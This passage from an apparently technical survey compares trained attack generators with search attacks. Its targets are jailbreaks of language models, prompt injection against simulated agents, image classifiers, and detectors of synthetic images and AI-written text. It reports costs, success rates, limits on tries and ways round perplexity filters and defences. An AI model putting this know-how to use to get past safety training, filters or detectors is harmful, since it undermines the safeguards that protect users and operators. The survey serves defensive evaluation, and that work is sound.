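where $c$ is a constant and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard to break. They used results from 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. That could save a tester a lot of calls. The shape of the curve is in dispute, however. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success rates don't follow a clean power law, and uses a different distribution.

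The *SALSA* data can't settle the matter. The 5% is five successes in 100, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Five repeats of the 100-try test averaged 98.6%, much closer to the independent-tries figure than 96%.

Repetition may also account for some of the successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no attack. A judge model marked at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. When they sent each request only once, the same judge marked no answers as harmful. A test that allows 100 tries should therefore include the plain request, sent 100 times, as a baseline.

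Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers would count about 39% of the requests the attack never broke as successes over 50 independent tries, and 63% over 100. A small human check on another target, Mistral-7b, gives some reassurance about *SALSA*, as four raters gave 20 of its successful answers an average of 4.3 out of 5 for harmfulness.

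With the tries curve, the cost formula can be filled in. Drawing straight lines between the measured points, an attacker who stops at the first success and gives up after 100 tries would make about 25 tries per request, or 26 per success. Suppose, for illustration, that the target takes five seconds to answer. For *SALSA*, the cost of each further success is then

$$k(g + t) \approx 26.3 \times (0.0004 + 5) \text{ s} \approx 131 \text{ s}$$

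For GCG, which makes one try per search, each success takes $(366.85 + 5)/0.22 \approx 1{,}690$ seconds. The generator's advantage shrinks from 39,000-fold to 13-fold, and nearly all of its time per success is now spent waiting for the target to answer. A generator that drew strings a thousand times faster would save this attacker about a hundredth of a second per success. The break-even point rises only from about 370 to 400 successes, because search is still much slower.

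An attacker who runs the target on their own hardware could shorten the five seconds by running many tries at once. On a hosted model, the operator can charge for every try. *The Trojan Example* (2025) puts the price of one GPT-4o query at about \$0.0036 for the kind of prompt it uses. At that price, 100 tries cost 36 cents, so the 45% success rate implies at most 80 cents per success, or less if the attacker stops early. On the same model, the standard form of AmpleGCG-Plus broke 1% of requests, which implies about \$36 per success. With strings from more source models, it broke 22%, which implies \$1.60. Both generators produce strings at almost no cost, so the difference in price comes almost entirely from $k$.

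These are small sums, but researchers have still limited their tests to save money. Kumar and colleagues used only half of their 100 requests on commercial models, because a single request can take hundreds of calls. *SALSA* repeats its test with different random numbers only on an open model, since each repeat on a commercial one would require paying for another 10,000 answers.

### What a limit of ten tries would leave

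Suppose that the operator of Llama-2-13b-chat could stop each attacker after ten tries at a request. If every try had an independent 5% chance, the attacker would break

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of requests. Differences in difficulty can only lower this figure. They can't lower it far, because the success rate has to reach 48% by the fifteenth try. A constant chance per try that gives 48% after 15 tries gives 35% after ten, and with requests of unequal difficulty the figure would be higher. Taking the measurements at face value, a limit of ten would therefore cut the success rate from 96% to between 35% and 40%.

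That is a useful improvement for an operator worried about one particular request, although the attacker's odds are still better than one in three, which is hardly safe. The limit changes little for an attacker who will take any success: they make about 20 to 23 tries per success with it, compared with 26 without it. The number falls slightly because the limit forces the attacker to give up early on hard requests and move on to easier ones.

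A limit on total tries across all requests would affect both attackers. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker limited to ten tries would average half a success. The limit works only if the operator can recognise the tries as attacks and stop the attacker from opening another account.

Limiting attempts also works only against attacks that need many tries. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which tested a different attack on four models, found that a limit protected the stronger models considerably and the weaker ones very little. He et al. measured an attack called ReNeLLM that broke an average of 98.7% of requests across five models, with only 3.9 calls to the target on average. ReNeLLM uses another language model to rewrite and check each prompt before sending it, which raises $g$ in the formula but lowers $k$. A limit of ten calls would do little to stop it, so an operator who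 chose the limit from *SALSA*'s curve would still be vulnerable to attacks like ReNeLLM.

### How closely a generator must match its training strings

*SALSA* includes a short theorem about why a generator might work as well as the searches it learned from. Let $J(s)$ be the chance that a string $s$ breaks a randomly chosen request on a given target. Let $p$ be the distribution of strings from the generator, $q$ the distribution of strings from search, and $\text{Succ}$ the average of $J$ under either one. Then

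$$|\text{Succ}(p) - \text{Succ}(q)| \le d(p, q), \qquad d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |p(s) - q(s)|$$

The quantity $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of strings. If $d$ is 0.1 and strings from search work 50% of the time, strings from the generator work between 40% and 60% of the time.

The proof takes two lines. Because $J$ lies between 0 and 1, dropping the negative terms and replacing $J$ by 1 in the others can only increase the sum:

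$$\text{Succ}(p) - \text{Succ}(q) = \sum_s \big(p(s) - q(s)\big) J(s) \le \sum_{s:\, p(s) > q(s)} \big(p(s) - q(s)\big) = d(p, q)$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the same limit in the other direction. (The last equality holds because both distributions sum to 1, so the positive and negative differences are equal in size.)

The theorem is correct but barely constrains a generator that produces new strings. *SALSA* takes $q$ to be the uniform distribution over the 1,686 training strings. Any other string has probability zero under $q$, so if 90% of the generator's output is new, the distance between its output distribution and $q$ is at least 0.9. The bound then allows almost any success rate. It is tight only for a generator that mostly repeats its training strings, and an attacker who already has the corpus doesn't need such a generator.

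The bound also covers only a single try. The corresponding limit on the chance of breaking a given request within $N$ independent tries is $N$ times the distance. At 100 tries, the bound rules something out only if the distance is below 0.01.

Finally, $J$ is defined for one target and one set of requests. If the developer retrains the target, every $J(s)$ can change, and the bound limits only the gap between the generator and the stored strings on the new model. Both could drop to zero or work better than before without violating the bound.

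## Compare published cases: image classifiers and detectors of synthetic images

Researchers trained generators to attack image classifiers years before anyone trained one to attack a language model. Because pixel values are continuous, an attacker with a copy of the classifier can train a generator directly on the classifier's gradients. This training happens once and doesn't require any searches for attacks.

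### A network that alters the image

The idea came from artistic style transfer, in which software repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The first version ran a separate optimization for every photograph, until other researchers trained a network to do the job in one pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, made the same change for adversarial examples. Their network $g$ takes an image $x$ and outputs an altered image $g(x)$. In training, it minimizes

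$$\beta \, L_{\text{image}}(g(x), x) + L_{\text{label}}(f(g(x)), r)$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack. The first term grows as the altered image moves away from the original. The second grows as the classifier's output moves away from $r$, the output the attacker wants, which puts a chosen label first and leaves the other labels in their old order. A smaller $\beta$ lets the network change the image more. On handwritten digits, cutting $\beta$ tenfold raised one network's success rate from 67% to 91%, but the digits looked less like the originals.

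Each network worked mainly on the classifier it was trained against. One network succeeded 82.5% of the time on that classifier but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. The rate was 15.7% on one of the four, which differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights. When Baluja and Fischer trained a network against three classifiers at once, it succeeded about 35% and 64% of the time on two others.

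On photographs, success also depended on the label the attacker wanted. The best network made a leading classifier label 92% of images as soccer balls, while two other networks almost never got it to label an image as a volcano. Training a network took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier.

### AdvGAN's speed and its limits

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network to make the changes harder to see. Their attack, AdvGAN, minimizes three terms:

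$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the target gives the label the attacker wants. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ comes from the second network, which learns to tell altered images from originals, so the generator has to learn changes that this network misses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ penalizes only changes larger than a set size. In a test on digits, the attack's success rate was 98.3% with all three terms and 91.1% without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$.

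AdvGAN produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, while an optimization attack took more than three hours. AdvGAN was therefore more than a million times faster, excluding the time to train its generator. But a crude search that takes a single gradient step needed only 0.06 seconds for the same job.

The results were much weaker when the attacker had no copy of the target. In that case, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the target's answers and built the generator against the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the attack had success rates of 10.3% and 13.3% on two targets when the surrogate had learned only from ordinary images. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when Xiao and colleagues repeatedly sent the generator's latest images to the target and used its answers to correct the surrogate. Those queries are part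 of the one-time cost in the cost formula, and an operator who notices them can interrupt the attack before the generator is finished.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, also held up well. Against these classifiers, AdvGAN succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of digits and roughly 14% to 29% of the colour photographs. An attacker who adapted to the defence might do better, because Xiao and colleagues built these attacks against the undefended models.

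AdvGAN also took first place among attackers without a copy of the model in a public contest to fool a hardened digit classifier. The headline result of "92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread, is the share of altered digits that the classifier still read correctly. With a copy of the model, AdvGAN lowered that share to 88.93%. At that rate, an attacker who can use any success gets at most about 110 from 1,000 images, with almost no effort, but one who needs a particular image misread will usually fail, however fast the generator is.

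### The amortization gap

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) gives a name to what a generator loses by handling every case with the same network. Variational autoencoders are models in which one network estimates the hidden variables behind each training example. The paper defines the amortization gap as the loss of quality that comes from sharing that network across all examples instead of optimizing for each one. In the notation that Amos uses, where a low score $f$ means a good solution, the gap for an attack on image $x$ is

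$$\text{gap}(x) = f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x) - \min_y f(y; x) \ge 0$$

if the generator and the search may make changes of the same size. No generator can beat a perfect search, so the gap is never negative. Real searches stop early, though, and a generator can beat those. In the digit contest, the best of the searches that Xiao and colleagues compared left the classifier with 91.69% accuracy, nearly three points more than AdvGAN did.

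The gap between a generator and a long search matters little on an easy target, because many different changes fool the classifier and even a mediocre one will do. On a hard target few changes work, so a generator whose output is slightly wrong may fail where a long search would succeed. A generator's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence would also survive search.

### One pattern for every image

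A universal perturbation is the limiting case of amortization. The attacker computes one pattern $v$ and adds it to every image, so a further attack costs a single addition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern that satisfies two conditions:

$$\lVert v \rVert \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(\hat{k}(x + v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

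The first keeps the pattern faint, and the second requires it to change the classifier's label $\hat{k}$ for most images. The method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't fool the classifier on an image, the method finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and scales the result back within the limit. It repeats this until enough images change label.

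The patterns changed each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and they changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 images, but 500 were enough to fool one network on over 30% of new photographs. Some patterns also worked on other networks, and one built for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five others. After the researchers retrained a network on such patterns, a new pattern computed for it still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

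Blocking a known pattern offers little protection, because an attacker can shuffle the images used to compute it and get a quite different pattern that works about as well. The attacker does give up control of the outcome, since most images moved to a few dominant labels that the attacker had not chosen. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), later researchers extended universal patterns to object detection and to systems that label each region of a picture.

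Some generators effectively learn a single universal perturbation. Two of Baluja and Fischer's networks learned to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph. One of these patterns looked like part of a soccer ball. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found the same behaviour in two more recent generators. In one of them, the pattern strongly disturbed a handful of the surrogate's internal features and left 83% largely unaffected.

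Nakka and Alahi responded by training a separate generator for each feature, then trying the outputs of several on the same image. This requires more one-time computation. Screening 512 generators at 15 minutes each takes 128 hours, and the best 40 must then be fully trained. They tested the attack on 41 classifiers. Some, like the surrogate, were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Others were transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image, or hybrids of the two.

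| Tries per image | 16 convolutional networks | 18 hybrids and others | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 53.6% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| 40 | 96.2% | 79.1% | 53.5% |

A limit on tries would therefore do little to protect a classifier that resembles the surrogate, but allowing one try instead of 40 would halve the attack's success rate against the transformers.

### Generators and search on the same targets

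Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred published attacks on the same 1,000 photographs. By default, they built each attack on one surrogate, ResNet-50, and tested it on 13 classifiers, including the surrogate itself and five with defences. The table compares a basic search (I-FGSM) with the search (OPS) and the generator (LTP) that had the highest averages.

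| Classifier | Basic search | Best search | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, convolutional | 36.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ViT, a transformer | 7.5% | 90.6% | 53.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 39.7% | 60.9% | 41.1% |
| Smoothed with random noise | 26.2% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| Cleans the image with a diffusion model | 8.7% | 88.9% | 26.0% |
| Average over all 13 | 27.7% | 91.2% | 75.1% |

The generator matches the best search on an ordinary convolutional network but does much worse than it on the defended classifiers in the table. Even these results overstate the generator's strength, because the success rate counts every wrong label, including mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack. Basic search transfers badly, so its 39.7% success rate on the adversarially trained model is probably mostly ordinary error, and the generator's rate is only 1.4 points higher.

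Attacks that aim for a chosen label avoid this problem, because a classifier's ordinary errors rarely produce that label. M3D, the best generator for this task, had an average success rate of 46.8% across the 13 classifiers, but 3.5% or less on four of the five defended ones. The OPS search reached 36% to 49% on the same four.

Attacks on defended image classifiers may therefore still require extra computation that generators have not eliminated. The benchmark can't show how much, because it reports success rates, not computing time. Wang and colleagues observe that many recent searches are stronger because they compute gradients on many altered copies of each image, and ask researchers to report how much computation this takes. They also warn against comparing attacks of different kinds, partly because an attacker can combine them.

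The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the design of the generator. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained a generator against two transformers that had learned from unlabelled images. The generator fooled the transformer Swin-B on 59.8% of images. An older kind of generator fooled Swin-B on 12% to 27% of images when trained against convolutional networks, but on 62.1% when trained against an ordinary transformer.

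### Tricker and the detection of synthetic images

Detectors of synthetic images try to tell pictures made by AI from photographs. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, attacked four of them with a generator called Tricker. (Image generators such as Stable Diffusion appear below as "image models", to keep them apart from generators of attacks.)

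Tricker is a small network, with about 8 million parameters, that takes in a synthetic image $x$ and redraws it as $\tilde{x}$. The detector stays fixed during training while Tricker learns to minimize

$$-\alpha \log p(\text{real} \mid \tilde{x}) + \beta \, \text{RMSE}(x, \tilde{x})$$

The first term is low when the detector classifies the redrawn image as real, and the second is low when the pixels have barely changed. Baluja and Fischer's networks make much the same trade-off. Awad and colleagues trained each version of Tricker on 4,000 pictures from one image model and tested it on 2,000 other pictures. They used five image models, from BigGAN to Stable Diffusion 3.5, and four detectors, for a total of 20 combinations.

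Detectors flagged an average of 90.4% of synthetic images (their recall) before the attack. Average recall fell to 0.71% when Tricker had trained against the same detector and image model. Two strong searches, MIG and MuMoDIG, brought it to 1.56% and 0.35%, so there was hardly any amortization gap on these easy targets.

Tricker takes 13 milliseconds per image. Each training time below is the average number of passes through the data multiplied by the time per pass, on one graphics card.

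| Detector | Recall before attack | Training time | Search time per image (MIG, MuMoDIG) | Images to break even (MIG, MuMoDIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 93.5% | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s, 0.49 s | 7,956, 5,954 |
| RINE | 96.0% | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s, 2.16 s | 1,296, 4,693 |
| D³ | 87.6% | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s, 5.55 s | 608, 1,730 |
| SPAI | 84.3% | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s, 2.35 s | 1,322, 4,998 |

The longer it takes to search for an attack on a detector, the fewer images Tricker tends to need before the time it saves makes up for its training. But search was already fast here, since an attacker with a copy of D³ could get one fake image past it in 16 seconds. Tricker makes a difference to someone with a great many images. For a million images, MIG would need about six months on one GPU, while Tricker would need under four hours plus its training time.

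**Image quality.** The redrawn images stay close to the originals. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, Tricker averaged 0.041, against 0.188 for MIG and 0.154 for MuMoDIG. But the comparison differs greatly between detectors. Against RINE, Tricker changed pixels by about 3.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the searches changed them by about 10. Against GramNet, Tricker changed them by 6.4, while the searches changed them by less than 2. Tricker's worst results show ring-like marks, and in one picture of a sea turtle the sand turned reddish. Awad and colleagues caution that no computed score fully replaces a test with human viewers.

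**New image models.** Awad and colleagues tested whether an attacker must retrain for each image model. They held out one of five models at a time and averaged the results on it from the versions of Tricker trained on the other four. Recall still fell substantially in most cases, though D³ held up better on BigGAN pictures, with a recall of 42.6%. Tricker seems to learn the detector's weaknesses more than the quirks of one image model, so an attacker can often train it once and use it on pictures from several models.

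**Other detectors.** Tricker was much less reliable against detectors it had not trained against. A version trained against RINE cut GramNet's recall to 6.2%, even on pictures from unfamiliar image models, but a version trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.4%, the same as with no attack. Across all pairs of different detectors, recall averaged 68.0% under Tricker, 51.1% under MuMoDIG and 45.8% under MIG. The search attacks were clearly more effective here, though they often damaged the picture more visibly.

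### What this means for services that use such detectors

A service that runs a published detector unchanged should assume that attackers have a copy. An attacker with a copy needs about three hours of computing, once, to defeat the detector, and almost no computing per picture afterwards. A recall of 90% on ordinary synthetic images does not show how well the detector will catch images from these attackers.

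Using a private detector helps a service, but how much depends on how closely the detector resembles the public ones. The average of 68.0% is a poor estimate for any particular service because results for individual pairs range from 6.2% to 96.4%. The useful test is to attack the private detector with generators trained on each public one and take the lowest recall.

Ordinary handling of uploads can also interfere with the attack. When Awad and colleagues compressed the altered images as JPEGs, recall under a matched Tricker attack rose from 0.71% to 32%, while under MIG it fell from 1.56% to 0.46%. For a Tricker attack built on a different detector, recall after compression averaged 54.8%, compared with 55.1% for compressed, unattacked images, so the transferred attack added almost nothing to the effect of compression. But compression by itself cut GramNet's recall from 93.5% to 0.5%, so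 a service should measure recall on images that have been through its own upload process before it worries about generators.

The study covers only small images (256 by 256 pixels) and leaves out watermarks, combinations of detectors and adversarial training. Its attackers also never query the target detector, although many services answer such queries, if only by labelling or removing a picture. AdvGAN's success rate on colour photographs rose from about 10% to about 80% once its surrogate could learn from the target's outputs. A private detector that attackers can query freely may therefore do much worse than these transfer results suggest.

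## Compare published cases: language models and text detectors

A generator that writes text learns from strings that a search has found, or from a score for each attempt. It can't learn directly from a target's gradients the way Tricker did, because gradients don't pass back through the choice of whole tokens. Most of the targets in the published tests date from 2023 or 2024, and the newest are small models from 2025.

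### AmpleGCG and the strings that search passes over

In a single run, GCG can test 192,000 candidate strings and pass over thousands that work. Liao and Sun traced this to the loss, which is a poor guide to whether a string will succeed. The loss covers all the tokens of the agreeing opening that the attack tries to elicit, so it can be low overall while the first token is still unlikely. The target may then begin with "Sorry" and refuse.

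Liao and Sun trained their generator, AmpleGCG, on about 200 successful strings for each training request, some 64,000 in all. For AmpleGCG-Plus, Kumar and colleagues used about 100 times as many strings and a stricter judge of which ones succeeded. They reused Liao and Sun's searches for the version that targets Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the extra strings required no new searches.

AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 200 tries per request, but that rate depends partly on a lenient judge. The rate fell to 90% when Kumar and colleagues counted only answers that a second judge also marked as harmful. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 90% with 100 tries, so the better training data halved the number of tries needed for that result.

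Both teams also attacked OpenAI's commercial models, using generators trained on strings from four open models. The table compares these generators with strings saved from one shared GCG search. Each test used 50 requests.

| Target | Saved strings, 140 tries | AmpleGCG, 200 tries | AmpleGCG-Plus, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 56% | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2% | 6% | 12% |
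| GPT-4o, May 2024 | not tested | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | not tested | 20% | 24% |

The generators clearly beat the saved strings on GPT-3.5, even allowing for their extra tries. On the other models, the attacks failed on most requests, and AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on only one more request than AmpleGCG on GPT-4o. A small addition to every string raised AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate on GPT-4 to 22%.

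Kumar and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with a defence called circuit breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when a harmful answer begins to form. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on none of the usual 100 test requests and on 10 of a larger set of 520. At 200 tries per request, that is about 10,400 tries per success, or more than 14 hours if each answer takes five seconds. The defence greatly increased $k$, the number of tries per success, without increasing the compute needed to produce each string. An adaptive attacker would probably need fewer tries, because this generator was trained only on strings that worked on the undefended model.

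Liao and Sun had planned to share AmpleGCG only with verified organisations, because they feared misuse. Later the same year, they and their colleagues released AmpleGCG-Plus and its training data to the public.

### Readable attacks and filters for gibberish

GCG's strings look like gibberish, and so do AmpleGCG's, so a defender can try to filter them out. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a string of $T$ tokens $q_1, \dots, q_T$,

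$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(q_t \mid \text{the text before it})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. GCG's strings have a perplexity of around 90,000, so a filter can catch them without blocking many ordinary prompts.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to write readable additions to a request. Its loss adds a penalty for unlikely text to the usual attack loss. In each round of training, a short search guided by the current generator finds strings that lower the loss, and the generator then trains on them. As the generator improves, it suggests better candidates for the next search. Because the searches supply the training strings, the attacker doesn't need a set of existing attacks to start with.

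The trained generator writes a string in one to two seconds, while the searches it was compared with took 20 minutes to several hours. A revised version of *AdvPrompter* (2024) reports about 16 hours of training on two data-centre graphics cards for a target with 7 billion parameters. In that time, an attacker could run about 50 GCG searches of 20 minutes each. Nearly all such searches succeed on Vicuna-7B, so the generator breaks even there after about 50 successes, not counting the tries each success takes. The rule of thumb predicts about 312, the number of requests in the training set. The generator breaks even sooner because its short searches took under 20 seconds each on average, including the training between them.

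AdvPrompter was tested on three open models from 2023. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 88% of new requests against Vicuna-7B and 96% against Mistral-7B, but only 8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Starting from strings that worked on another model raised the Llama-2 figure to 46%. *GASP* (2024), which presents a rival generator, criticises AdvPrompter for adapting poorly to the model it targets.

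These rates come from a judge that counts any response without refusal keywords as a success. With a stricter judge, the rate fell to 73% for Vicuna-7B and 86% for Mistral-7B. Kumar and colleagues measured a 4% success rate for AdvPrompter on GPT-4o, using 200 tries and two judges. Paulus and colleagues published the final version of the AdvPrompter paper at the ICML conference in 2025. Its abstract is more cautious than the first version's, calling the results "highly competitive" instead of state-of-the-art and no longer mentioning an 800-fold speed-up.

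A perplexity filter still seems worth having. AdvPrompter's readable strings had a perplexity of about 12 on Vicuna-7B, so a filter would have to let them through. But on Llama-2-7B-Chat they succeeded far less often than AmpleGCG's gibberish. The tests used different judges and numbers of tries, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain. Forcing attackers to write readable text may therefore increase the number of tries they need against a well-trained target. However, a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt is easy to fool. Liao and Sun found a simple way to lower that average while keeping the gibberish, and AmpleGCG then succeeded on 80% of requests with 100 strings. A filter that scores each part of the prompt separately would be harder to fool this way.

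Developers can also train a model to refuse AdvPrompter's output. After Paulus and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to do this, using 2,000 generated attacks, the original generator's success rate within six tries fell from 93% to 2%. But when they trained the generator further against the hardened model, the attack recovered to about a third of its former effectiveness.

### Learning from a reward

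Several newer generators learn by reinforcement. The generator writes a group of attempts for the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. Training makes an attempt more likely in future if it did better than the rest of its group, as measured by

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing. So when attacks on a target almost never succeed, training a generator against it takes many attempts, just as attacking it directly does, unless the attacker finds a way to reward near misses.

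Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, first trained an attack generator, a language model with 7 billion parameters, against weakened copies of the target. They also rewarded it for attempts that differed from one another. The generator succeeded on 89.5% of test requests against Vicuna-7B and 65.5% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Against commercial models from 2024, it succeeded on 62% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude 3.5. Successful attacks took about two tries on average, with a limit of five.

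That is a much lower $k$ than AmpleGCG's, and a limit of ten tries would hardly affect the attack. The break-even point is unknown because the paper lists the hardware (eight data-centre graphics cards) but not the training time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that training is slow and takes a lot of computing, and that safety classifiers easily detect the generator's prompts. The success rates therefore probably greatly overstate how well the attack would work against a service that screens its inputs.

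Prompt injection is harder for a generator because the target has to take a particular action, such as sending money to a particular account, and not just be generally willing to comply. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to do this, using a method called AutoInject. They had a second model compare each attempt with the best one so far, so that failed attempts also gave a useful reward. They tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant tasks in which the attacker's text is hidden in material such as an email.

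| Target | Best hand-written template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), banking tasks, with an extra filter | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025), hardest tasks | 3.1% | 21.9% |

Meta-SecAlign is an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The result is a reason not to test such a defence only with known templates.

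The attacks in this table are not amortized, however. AutoInject trained separately for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using up to 260 queries each time, so it was in effect a search that used a learning algorithm. On GPT-5 nano it needed roughly 2,000 queries per success, most of them on combinations where it never succeeded, and the next success would take about as many again.

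In a separate test of reuse, Chen and colleagues took strings trained on five tasks against GPT-5 nano, using at most 1,300 queries, and tried them on other tasks and models. They compared these strings with RL-Hammer, a true generator that other researchers designed to be trained once and used for many attacks. RL-Hammer had been trained on 114 tasks with 3,900 queries. On eight combinations from across the benchmark, the saved strings succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o mini, compared with 25% for RL-Hammer. Against GPT-5 nano, RL-Hammer did better, at 25% to 10%, but only because it succeeded on two banking tasks like those it was trained on.

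Eight combinations are too few to say much about transfer. The saved strings succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in this test, but 2% of the time in another test with one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks. In the eight-combination test, they also reduced how often Gemini completed the user's own task, from 50% without an attack to 7%, which a user might well notice.

Learning from a reward replaces the one-time work of running searches with attempts made during training, and each further attack still takes $k(g + t)$. This matters most to the operator of a hosted model, who never sees searches run on an open surrogate but could notice the thousands of failed attacks sent during reward training.

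### Cheap attacks without a trained generator

Attacks can also take little compute without any amortization. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe LIAR, an attack that involves no training. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue each harmful request in many different ways, and sent the results to the target until one worked. They report that LIAR runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier attacks that add strings to a request. The table gives their averages over six small open models.

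| | GCG | AdvPrompter | LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, including any training | 1 minute | 22 hours | 37 seconds |
| Time per string | 15 minutes | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Success in 1 try | 86% | 46% | 33% |
| Success in 10 tries | not tested | 73% | 60% |
| Success in 100 tries | not tested | 87% | 79% |

GCG takes about 26 hours to produce one string for each of the 104 requests in the test. To produce 100 strings per request, AdvPrompter takes a little over 22 hours, nearly all of it for training, and LIAR takes 14 minutes. These figures leave out the time the target takes to answer.

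LIAR also produces strings faster than AdvPrompter, so training AdvPrompter saves no production time. It does raise the chance of success per try. By linear interpolation between the measured points, an attacker who gives up after 100 tries makes about 42 tries per success with LIAR and 26 with AdvPrompter. If each answer takes five seconds, AdvPrompter saves about 80 seconds per success and makes up for its training time after roughly 1,000 successes. The break-even point comes sooner if the operator charges for tries or closes accounts. Limits on tries therefore make a trained generator more attractive relative to plain sampling, even though they hinder both.

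Training also seems to matter more on harder targets. With 100 tries, LIAR and AdvPrompter had similar success rates on Llama 3.3 70B (2024), at 96% and 94%, but on GPT-4.1 (2025) LIAR reached only 37% and AdvPrompter 62%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched off both the training and the comparison model in AutoInject, leaving plain sampling. On banking tasks, plain sampling succeeded against GPT-4.1 nano 91% of the time, compared with 98% for the full method. On GPT-5 nano, it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 37%.

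The reported success rates on GPT-4.1 are probably far too high for both attacks. Beetham and colleagues checked only the first 30 or so tokens of each answer for refusal keywords, and they note that a long addition can change the meaning of the request. AdvPrompter's 62% on GPT-4.1 is hard to reconcile with the 4% that Kumar and colleagues measured on GPT-4o with twice as many tries, unless most of the difference comes from how the studies judged success.

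Beetham and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sampling should work. Let $\rho_0$ be the untrained model's distribution over strings and $\rho^\star$ that of an ideal attacker. Their theorem states that after $N$ samples,

$$\text{gap to the ideal attacker} \le \frac{\text{KL}(\rho^\star, \rho_0)}{N - 1}$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound suggests that sampling soon catches up if the untrained model already writes something like a good attack. But it can't describe the plain success rate. Suppose that only one string works, and that the untrained model writes it once in a million samples. The KL term is then $\ln(10^6) \approx 13.8$, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.14 after 100 samples, while the true chance of success is about 0.0001. On a target like that, an attacker needs search or training.

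A defender can use the same distinction. If plain sampling breaks a system within a few dozen tries, the effort of searching for an attack wasn't protecting it, so a trained generator changes little.

### Paraphrasers that evade text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text face a similar attack, in which a language model learns to reword a passage so that it passes as human-written. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 AI-written texts. They rewarded it for evading two detectors and, to a lesser extent, for keeping the meaning. Based on their settings, about 240,000 paraphrases were scored during training. The trained model then rewrote each new text once, without querying any detector.

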